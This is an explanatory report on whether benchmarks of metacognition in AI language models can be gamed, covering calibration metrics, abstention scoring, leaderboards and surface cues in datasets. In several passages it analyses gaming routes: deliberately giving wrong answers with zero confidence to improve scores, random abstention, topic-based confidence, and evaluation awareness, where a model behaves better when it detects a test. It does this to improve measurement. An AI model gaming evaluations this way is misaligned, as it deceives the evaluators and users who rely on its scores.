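# Can tests of metacognition in AI models be gamed? Training to the score, surface cues and evaluation awareness

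## What does a metacognition benchmark measure, and what would it mean to game one?

Metacognition is a system's ability to monitor and control its own thinking. Monitoring means judging whether one is right, and control means acting on that judgment. A student revising for an exam is monitoring when she notices that she couldn't explain chapter four. She exercises control when she stops rereading chapter three, which she knows well, and goes back to chapter four. Psychologists have long studied both abilities in people, and there is some evidence of monitoring in other animals.

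Since about 2023, researchers have applied the term to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of this work. A system that advises clinicians may need to say "I don't know" and pass the case to a doctor when the evidence conflicts or a key fact about the patient is missing. The system is monitoring itself when it estimates that its answer would probably be wrong, and exercising control when it withholds that answer. Monitoring does not always lead to control. Liu and colleagues report that models often fail to adapt their behavior even when they have usable information about how they will perform.

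A metacognition benchmark is a standard set of tasks that scores models on monitoring, control or both. Two designs are common. In one, a model answers questions and states its confidence in each answer, and researchers compare that confidence with the results. They may measure calibration (whether 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right) or discrimination (whether the model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones). The other tests abstention, or declining to give a definite answer. Researchers mix in questions with no correct answer and give credit for declining them. MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark that the survey describes, does this with multiple-choice questions about fictional concepts and with malformed questions.

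Researchers don't agree on what metacognition benchmarks measure. Liu and colleagues find no consensus definition of metacognition for language models, and they note that many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. This makes gaming harder to discuss, because nobody can show that a score rose without the trait improving until they have defined the trait.

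### Why the score matters to anyone

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article by psychologists and computer scientists, argues that wiser metacognition would make AI systems more robust in new environments, easier to explain, more cooperative and safer.

Johnson and colleagues argue that people need wisdom for problems they can't solve by calculation, because the values at stake share no common scale or because nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. People handle these problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies: rules of thumb, stories about how things will unfold, and formal procedures. These strategies often give conflicting answers. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice. So people also need metacognitive strategies to seek out missing information,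 choose between the answers and check that the result is sensible. In one example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history than she does. More expertise in cardiology would not have helped her, because she needed to notice what she didn't know and defer to someone who did.

Johnson and colleagues treat metacognition as central to wisdom but not the whole of it, since most psychological models of wisdom also include concern for other people. They call the kind that matters most for wisdom perspectival metacognition, which means coordinating several viewpoints on a messy problem. Existing benchmarks mostly test a more modest skill, checking one's memory or reasoning on a task with a right answer, and they do so through the calibration of confidence. Johnson and colleagues see the appeal of such tests, which are tractable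 and can separate metacognition from skill at the underlying task, but they think the tests miss the richness of everyday problems. Even without gaming, then, it is doubtful to infer perspectival metacognition from a calibration score, or wisdom from metacognition alone.

Johnson and colleagues recommend benchmark scenarios with enough context to resemble real situations, and scoring that covers the reasoning as well as the outcome. Tasks borrowed from psychology experiments need new content with the same structure, because the originals appear in training data. Human raters could score a model's reflections on a dilemma against criteria fixed in advance. They write that even these improvements would not replace testing models in the real world.

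They also describe something very close to gaming. Ordinary training rewards a model's outputs, whatever reasoning produced them, so an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A system trained this way could often reproduce a wise person's decisions without being metacognitively wise. Yet they also suggest giving a model benchmark cases, asking for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding only the correct combination. That might work as training, but it would also make the benchmark a training target.

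Pressure on such scores seems likely to grow, because metacognition is now part of a prominent scheme for measuring AI progress. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including metacognition. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities.) Under metacognition, the paper lists knowledge of one's own limits, monitoring (including calibrated confidence and noticing errors) and control (including correcting errors). It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people each system outperforms.

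They also name metacognition among the areas where good benchmarks are scarce, and DeepMind funded a contest to fill the gap. The company's March 17 announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), opened the contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Metacognition was one of five tracks. The $200,000 prize pool included $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

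A claim like "better than 80% of adults at knowing its own limits" would be valuable to a company selling an AI system, so developers will plausibly work to raise the number. Some researchers already train models on a version of this measure. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully after metacognitive accuracy was added as a reward signal. This may well be a real improvement, but anyone judging it now has to ask whether the measure still means what it did before models were trained on it.

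Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind judge a system by what it can accomplish and deliberately leave open how it does so, whereas Johnson and colleagues want to judge the process. DeepMind's standard is easier to apply and is enough to define gaming. A model's score is undeserved to the extent that it rises without a matching improvement in monitoring or control that would hold up under new wording, on tasks the model did not train on, and in ordinary use. A model could meet this standard through a process quite unlike human reflection.

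### Goodhart's law

The general worry is much older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways this happens. Each involves a goal and a measurable proxy for it. For a metacognition benchmark, the goal is for the model to monitor itself and use what it learns, and the proxy is the score.

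Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. In the simplest model the proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error:

M = G + error

Selecting for high M favors both high G and lucky errors. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best calibration score. If half of the variance in scores between versions is noise, and the noise and the true differences are both normally distributed, a version that scored ten points above average is expected to be only about five points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly benign, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest to overcome, because a statistician can adjust the winner's score downward to account for the noise.

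Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a proxy outside the range where anyone has checked it. Among models that rarely decline a question, those that decline somewhat more often may well be better at recognizing their ignorance. But pushing abstention far enough produces a model that declines almost everything, for which that relationship no longer holds. This failure is harder to predict because behavior changes abruptly and data from ordinary models don't show it.

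In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models trained against an imperfect automated judge, gives a language-model example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but training a model toward length makes its answers longer without making them better. Hedging could work the same way. People who are unsure write "I may be wrong", so graders may come to read the phrase as a sign of humility. A developer can train a model to use the phrase without changing its ability to tell when it is wrong.

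Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. That agent could be a company that wants a high rank and searches for the prompt that makes its model look most modest. It could also be the model itself, if it behaves differently when it detects a test than it does in use. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says the models in its experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, so it leaves this variant out of its predictions, but it warns that later models might be strong enough.

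El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies between measure and goal are (the tail of their distribution). In metacognition, a weak failure would be a model that sounds more modest but is no more reliable, and a strong one would be a model that now declines questions it used to answer correctly.

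### Three routes to an undeserved score

For a metacognition benchmark, these mechanisms can operate through the questions, through the training or through the conditions of the test.

A surface cue is a feature of a question's wording, length or format that predicts the correct label but has no bearing on the ability under test. Suppose a test writer makes every unanswerable medical question by inserting an invented drug name. A model that declines any question that contains an unfamiliar name will get those questions right, but it will also decline an answerable question about a rare but real drug. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the model has never seen the test before. Burnell and colleagues raise a related concern, that quirks of a single task can inflate performance on it, so they ask for tasks in several structures and formats.

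Training on the score can go wrong even when the questions are flawless. Rewarding a model for good calibration may teach it to examine its answers, or it may teach a simpler habit, such as subtracting fifteen points from every confidence figure. If the model was overconfident by about that much, the subtraction removes the average error but leaves the model no better at identifying its mistakes. The blogger zxsimon, whose team won the executive-functions track of the DeepMind contest, writes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that even if training makes a model's reported confidence accurate, it is unclear whether that confidence affects anything the model does next.

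The remaining route is evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to recognize that someone is testing it. The questions and the training may be sound, and the model may be able to monitor itself, but it does so more when the prompt looks like an exam. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities, and they leave propensities out of their taxonomy. A model that monitors itself only when tested has the capability but lacks the propensity, so its capability score could be accurate and still mislead people who rely on the model in their work.

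The distinction matters mainly because each route needs a different remedy. Rewriting the questions removes a surface cue but does not undo a habit the model learned from a reward. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorizing them, but the model can still recognize them as test questions. The routes can also combine, as when training on a benchmark with a surface cue teaches the model to use that cue.

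### Why metacognition might resist gaming

There is a reasonable argument that metacognition tests are hard to game. A leaked answer key is enough to cheat on an ordinary knowledge test, because the correct answers are the same for every model. No such key exists for confidence, because the right confidence depends on which questions a particular model gets wrong. If a model memorizes an answer, high confidence in that answer becomes correct, but the model must still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones everywhere else. On this argument, scoring well requires a model to know its own errors, which is what the test is meant to measure. The argument is stronger for certain scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting what it really believes.

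This claim, which the report will test, has some gaps. It fits only questions that have answers, because the correct response to an unanswerable question is the same for every model, which is to decline. It also assumes that a model can find its errors only by examining itself, but some questions are hard for nearly everyone, and a model could lower its confidence on those by judging the question alone. And the argument is about what a model must be able to do during the test, so it doesn't show what the same model will do afterwards. We first need to define "score well", because some scores may reward a model that says the same thing about every answer.

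## Which scores can be raised without any self-knowledge?

Suppose two models each answer the same 200 questions and state a confidence in every answer. Both get 140 right. Model A reports 70% every time. Model B reports 95% on 100 answers, 95 of which are right, and 45% on the other 100, 45 of which are right. Someone who relies on Model B knows which answers to check first, while Model A's figures are no help because they are all the same.

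A test of metacognition should rank Model B higher, but only some scoring formulas do. The best-known measure of calibration gives both models a perfect score.

### Four ways to score stated confidence

That measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

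ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%. Model B's answers fall in two bins, and confidence matches accuracy in each. Both models therefore have an ECE of zero. A model can score well on ECE by getting its averages right, and Model A can do that from its overall accuracy alone, which a developer could look up and write into the prompt.

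Expected calibration error (ECE) can also change materially with the number of bins and how they are drawn, as Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a proposal for reforming benchmarks. A model might report 60% confidence on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and 80% confidence on an equal number it gets right 60% of the time. Narrow bins give this model an ECE of 0.20, but a single bin from 50% to 100% gives it zero, even though it is more confident on the questions it gets wrong more often.

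The Brier score avoids bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is again better. Model A is off by 0.30 on 70% of its answers and by 0.70 on the rest, so its score is 0.70 × 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.49 = 0.21. Model B scores 0.0475 on its confident half and 0.2475 on the other half, for an average of 0.1475, so it does have the better Brier score.

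AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Every comparison is a tie for Model A, so its AUROC is 0.50, the chance level. Model B's 140 right and 60 wrong answers make 8,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 5,225 of them and 2,950 are ties, which gives an AUROC of about 0.80. That would be very good for a real model. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured AUROC in 33 models on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The values ranged from 0.498 for the small Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

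AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it does not measure calibration. Subtracting fifteen points from every figure leaves it unchanged. A Model C that gives the same answers as Model B, but reports 99% where Model B reports 95% and 90% where Model B reports 45%, would have the same AUROC.

| | What it reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% always | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
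| Model B | 95% or 45% | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.80 |
| Model C | 99% or 90% | 0.245 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Model C separates its right and wrong answers as well as Model B does, yet its Brier score is worse than Model A's. A developer could fix Model C by relabeling its two confidence levels, but relabeling wouldn't help Model A, because its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This seems to me a serious fault in using the Brier score alone to benchmark metacognition, although Model C is the worse adviser for someone who takes the stated numbers at face value.

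The M-ratio comes from psychology and is meant to remove skill at the task from the measurement. Signal detection theory assumes that each statement in a true-or-false test produces a noisy internal signal in the person or model judging it, drawn from one bell curve if the statement is true and from another if it is false. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime") and measures how well the judge can do the task. A model that labels 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false statements as true has a d' of about 2.

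The researcher then uses the confidence ratings to work out what d' a judge with ideal metacognition would have needed to produce them. That value is meta-d'. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d', so a model with a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1 has an M-ratio of 0.5. Its confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as that of an ideal judge with a d' of 1. Liu and colleagues explain that the method is meant to isolate metacognitive sensitivity from both task performance and a general tendency to be confident. Model A's M-ratio would be zero because its confidence is the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

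Model B shows a limit of the method. If its questions were two-way choices and its errors fell evenly on both options, its d' would be about 1.05. An ideal judge with that d' would get roughly 80% right on the more confident half of its answers, but Model B gets 95%, so its M-ratio would be above 1. This happens because the theory assumes questions of equal difficulty. When some questions are plainly harder than others, a model can judge the difficulty from the question and gain information that d' doesn't account for. Mixing easy and hard questions in a test can therefore raise the M-ratio.

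### How changes in accuracy move the scores

A model that always reports its own average accuracy, a, has a Brier score of a × (1 − a). At 70% accuracy that is 0.21, and at 95% it is 0.0475. So if Model A learned enough to reach 95%, it would beat Model B's 0.1475 while still reporting one number for every question, with no improvement in its self-monitoring.

In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that calibration-based measures in general make a model's metacognition look good on easy tasks and bad on hard ones. Their alternative applies signal detection theory to language models. They first estimate a model's ability from its answers alone. Then they fit a second version of the theory to the answers and confidence ratings together, under the constraint that accuracy must rise with every step up in confidence, as it would for an ideal judge of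 itself. The fit shows how much ability such a judge would need to predict its failures as well as the model did. Their measure of metacognition is the gap between this figure and the first estimate. They report that it separated metacognition from task ability better than the calibration-based measures did on eight datasets.

AUROC has no fixed relation to accuracy, but it can still rise without any improvement in self-knowledge. Cacioli compared successive versions of models on questions that the older version had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 82.6% of the 321 questions that the older one had confidently got wrong, but its confidence still averaged 90.8 on 32 questions that it newly got wrong. It made fewer of the confident errors that had lowered the older model's score,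 but it was no better at doubting its remaining errors.

Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, had an AUROC of 0.798, up from 0.708 for Opus 4.1, and its confidence on questions both models got wrong fell from 89.1 to 81.2. Cacioli interprets this as better monitoring. That is plausible, but confidence also fell by about eight points on the questions that Opus 4.1 got wrong and Opus 4.5 got right, so some of the drop may be a general lowering of confidence. The later Opus 4.7 gives clearer evidence of better monitoring, because its average confidence on 31 newly wrong answers was only 71.5.

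A model can also improve these scores by deliberately giving wrong answers. Suppose Model A picks a fifth of the questions at random, answers them with nonsense, reports 0% confidence in each of those answers, and handles the rest as before. Its accuracy drops from 70% to 56%, but its ECE stays at zero, its Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.168, and its AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.73. Both scores improve only because the model gives low confidence to errors it made on purpose, and its confidence on the other questions still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

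The obvious defense against deliberately wrong answers is to score accuracy too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this in training by combining the Brier score with a score for correctness. If a right answer earns one point and the squared error of the stated confidence is subtracted, a model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average when it tries and reports 70% confidence. It earns nothing when it deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% confidence.

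### What a wrong answer should cost

Many benchmarks never ask for a confidence figure and only let the model answer or decline. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and an abstention earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect to earn

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ

from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Ravikumar traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on automatic recognition, and calls the cutoff the Chow threshold. With a penalty of 1 a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9 it should wait for 90%.

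The table shows the average score per question when Models A and B answer every question, and when Model B declines any question where its confidence is below the threshold.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | A or B answers everything | B uses its confidence | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

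With no penalty, Model B's ability to tell which half of its answers is less reliable doesn't improve its score, but with a penalty of 3 it improves the score a lot. Model A now does best by declining every question, because it can't tell which ones it would get right. In general, declining every question scores higher than attempting some whenever the model's accuracy on the questions it attempts is below the threshold. A somewhat overconfident model that makes an honest attempt can easily score below zero, while a program that prints "I don't know" 200 times scores zero.

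Random abstention has a similar effect. If a model declines a random half of the questions it would have answered, its expected score halves, so −40 becomes −20. Any model with a negative total can raise it this way without knowing anything about its own errors.

### Why most benchmarks reward guessing

Ordinary accuracy is the top row of the table, where the penalty is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason models keep producing confident falsehoods. They prove that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because some answer always has a chance of being right. On a four-option question, a blind guess is worth a quarter of a point on average, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable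 one that admits uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but it may still score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so the tests can shape behavior even if nobody trains on them directly. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few specialized hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

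"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty in the prompt. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would give the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. This is Chow's rule solved for the penalty, so a threshold of 75% goes with a penalty of 3. (The preprint prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) Some human exams have long worked like this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the threshold isn't stated, a bold model and a cautious one may each behave correctly for some threshold, and the benchmark rewards whichever happens to match the examiner's preference.

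A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers added a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The safeguard lowered all four models' scores on ordinary accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61 and Grok 4 from 0.49 to 0.36. When the prompt stated the scoring and a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer gained, the safeguard raised all four scores, with Gemini 3 Pro going from 0.46 to 0.55 and Grok 4 from 0.22 to 0.26. Even with no penalty, a version that picked the better of the two answers slightly raised accuracy. A developer therefore has a reason to adopt the safeguard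 when tracking stated-penalty scores and to drop it when tracking plain accuracy.

With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the prompt stated the stakes. They would have scored higher by declining every question. This is fairly direct evidence of overconfidence, because when the threshold was 75%, fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right.

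Stating the penalty makes it harder to game the test by declining a fixed share of questions, such as a third, because that share will be wrong at most thresholds. The model has to adjust how often it abstains, but doing so doesn't prove much self-knowledge. Model A could adjust knowing only its average accuracy, by answering everything when the threshold is below 70% and nothing when it is above. Model B still scores higher at every penalty from 1 upward in the table, so the size of the score is more informative than whether abstention rises with the threshold.

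Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a real question, so the usual benchmarks, which don't state one, are closer to everyday use. Including the scoring rules in a prompt also gives the model a very clear sign that it is being tested.

### Leaderboards that score abstention

At least one prominent leaderboard now penalizes wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its benchmark in November 2025, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how it works. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it gives no numerical threshold. Another model then grades each response as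 correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The AA-Omniscience Index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. A partially correct answer counts the same as an abstention. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, answering 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 at its high setting answered more questions correctly (39%), but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest, which works out to a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% correct but scores higher than GPT-5, at about −6, because it gave wrong answers far less often.

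Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth. They add that no real model came close to this, since the lowest share of questions attempted was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. That is a fair reply about the models they tested, but it is less reassuring if a developer sets out to raise the score, because nearly every model at launch had a negative score and could have improved it by declining questions at random.

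The benchmark's hallucination rate is even easier to improve. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including abstentions. Model A, which answers everything, has a hallucination rate of 100% (60 wrong answers out of 60 questions missed). If it declined a random half of the questions, it could expect 70 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 100 abstentions, and the rate would drop to 30 out of 130, or 23%. Its Index would also drop, from 40 to 20, because Model A is right more often than wrong. A reader could notice the trick by looking at both numbers, but the hallucination rate alone would show a great improvement.

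Other efforts partly address the problem. According to Ravikumar, the FACTS leaderboard, which tests factual accuracy, reports how often models hedge as well as how often they are right. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) rescored twelve existing benchmarks with a measure that accounts for how a model spreads its belief over the possible answers, including abstention. On half of the benchmarks, all six models tested had negative scores.

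### Publishing the whole range of thresholds

Any single penalty is somewhat arbitrary, since a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a pub quiz. Ravikumar therefore wants leaderboards to publish results across the full range of thresholds. Multiplying the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all three, doesn't change the ranking of the models. So leaderboards only need to vary one threshold between 0 and 1, as long as a right answer earns more than an abstention and a wrong answer earns no more than an abstention. Readers could then find the threshold that suits their use and see which model leads there.

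Ravikumar demonstrates this on published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. At a threshold of 50%, o1-preview comes first with a score of −5.4. At 67%, it falls to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet takes the lead with −32.9. Sonnet led because it declined 75% of the questions. It was right on fewer than a quarter of those it answered, compared with 47% for o1-preview. A program that declines everything would have beaten all eight models at both thresholds, and Ravikumar grants that its win would reveal nothing about capability. The sweep also shows the threshold at which each model stops being worth consulting, which is its accuracy on the questions it attempts.

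The sweep scores existing answers, which the models gave without being told the threshold. This takes little compute, but it can't distinguish Model A from Model B. If both answer all 200 questions, each gets 140 right and 60 wrong, so their scores are identical at every threshold. To tell them apart, a benchmark has to repeat the questions with stated penalties, as Kalai and colleagues do, or record a confidence for each answer. Ravikumar recommends recording confidences and having each leaderboard report abstention rates and a Brier or similar score for the answers a model commits to.

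Such a score is hard to compare across models because each model chooses which questions count towards it. If Model B declines the half of the questions it is weaker on, its Brier score on the rest improves from 0.1475 to 0.0475, though its self-knowledge has not changed. In the SimpleQA results, models left between 0.9% and 75.3% of questions unattempted. Ravikumar concludes that calibration figures are strictly comparable only between models with the same coverage.

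Missing data can also distort a score. Cacioli's software could not find a confidence figure in 980 of the 1,500 responses from GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, and filled in 50 for each. The first version of the study reported an AUROC of 0.530 for the model. After removing the filled-in values, Cacioli got 0.800, but on only 518 answers.

### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the kind that rewards honest forecasts and so seemed to make metacognition tests harder to game. Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is q, and the model reports p. Its expected Brier score is

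(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's report doesn't affect the second term. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so any other report makes the expected score worse. Many natural-looking scoring rules lack this property. If a benchmark averaged the plain distance between confidence and outcome without squaring it, a model with a 70% chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the benchmark would reward exaggerated confidence.

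So under a proper scoring rule, a model gains nothing by misreporting its probabilities. This rules out some crude ways of gaming the test, such as adding doubt to every answer to sound modest. But it holds only when the set of answers is fixed, which is why Model A could still raise its score by deliberately getting a fifth of its answers wrong. The score also doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from.

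Model B might get its 95% and 45% by checking its reasoning on each question, or it might get them from the topic alone. Suppose half of the questions ask for the capitals of large countries and half ask for the dates of minor treaties. Model B could report 95% for every capital and 45% for every treaty. A separate program could do the same if it were given only Model B's past accuracy on each topic and none of its answers, and it would get exactly the same Brier score and AUROC. The scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities, and these are accurate even though they are based only on the topic.

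Computing AUROC separately within each topic would expose this shortcut, because confidence that depends only on the topic scores 0.50 within any one topic. Overall and within-topic AUROC can differ widely in real models. Cacioli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485, about chance, on natural science. (The run was incomplete, and Cacioli warns that such profiles of single models are not reliable.) Even within a topic, some questions are longer, more obscure or more oddly phrased than others, and a model can lower its confidence on those without examining its own answer.

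## Can the wording of a question give away that it has no answer?

Surface cues often enter a benchmark through its writers' habits. Someone trying to write a question with no answer may phrase it differently from an ordinary question.

Researchers look for such cues with a partial-input test. They hide the part of each item needed to judge it properly, train a simple classifier on the rest, and test it on new items. Suppose each item has a passage and a question, and the task is to decide whether the passage contains the answer. The question alone should not be enough to decide this reliably. If half of the questions are unanswerable and a classifier that sees only the questions gets 80% of the labels right, something in the wording predicts the label. If it gets 50%, it found no cue, although a better classifier might.

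Researchers have used this test before in work on inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) cite work from 2018 in which classifiers saw only the second sentence and still got about 67% right on SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, compared with about a third for guessing.

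### A strong cue can be rare

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, one of the best-known datasets with unanswerable questions. It adds 53,775 of them to an existing set of answerable questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Rajpurkar and colleagues expected shortcuts and tried to prevent them by showing the paid workers who wrote the new questions answerable ones as examples. Each new question also had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer there, but a careless reader might offer the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

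These precautions didn't remove every cue. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of the training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, compared with a third of all the training questions. In the four other datasets they checked, neither figure was above 48%. Sen and Saffari suspect that the workers used negation more often when trying to write an unanswerable question.

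Overall, the wording of SQuAD 2.0 questions gives away fairly little about whether they have an answer. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) trained a classifier on the questions alone, and it labelled 63% of them correctly, compared with 50% for giving every question the same label. A model that also read the passages got 94.1%.

Both findings can hold because negation is rare. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions, only 9 depended on adding or removing a negation word. If, for example, 45 of 500 unanswerable questions and 7 of 500 answerable ones contain a negation word, then 87% of the questions with negation are unanswerable. But a program that declines those 52 questions and answers the rest makes the right choice on only 538 of the 1,000 (45 + 493), or 53.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

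A low score on a partial-input test therefore doesn't rule out a cue that nearly always works on the few questions that contain it. A model that learned such a cue could still wrongly treat a reasonable question as unanswerable, such as which countries have never hosted the Olympics.

A question-only test also misses cues that depend on the question and the passage together. Sen and Saffari found that models identified unanswerable questions more often when few of the question's words appeared in the passage. A model could exploit this cue by matching words, but a classifier given only the question can't detect it.

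The results should also be compared with the score a model would get by declining every question. In Sen and Saffari's test on SQuAD 2.0, that score would have been about 50 out of 100, because about half of the questions were unanswerable. When they removed the questions and left only the passages, their model scored 49.5, which was 65% of its normal score but no better than declining everything.

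### SelfAware and CREPE

Some benchmarks have no passage to hide, because the model must answer from memory and the question is its whole input. A knowledgeable reader can often tell from the question alone that it has no answer. To test whether the wording gives this away, a researcher can still use a classifier that has no such knowledge. A bag-of-words classifier, for example, learns from examples which words go with which label and ignores word order.

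Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tried this on SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary questions with questions that have no definite answer, often philosophical ones. The bag-of-words classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87, which here measures how well its score separates answerable from unanswerable questions, rather than right answers from wrong ones. The two kinds of question used different vocabulary because they came from different sources and covered different subjects.

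Wagner compared this with three signals from each of five small open models (2 to 14 billion parameters). The first was the model's confidence in its answer, calculated from the probabilities it gave to its own words. The second was its reply when asked whether it could answer the question correctly. The third came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden state, which is the set of numbers inside the model after it reads the question.

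Wagner then repeated the comparison on CREPE, using 500 ordinary questions and 500 with false premises. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter rested on a false assumption. One person asked how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, wrongly assuming that both forces act on the same object. Both kinds of question came from the same forum, and nobody wrote them for a benchmark, so their style should reveal much less about which ones have false premises.

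| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Reply when asked "can you answer this?" | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Probe of the hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

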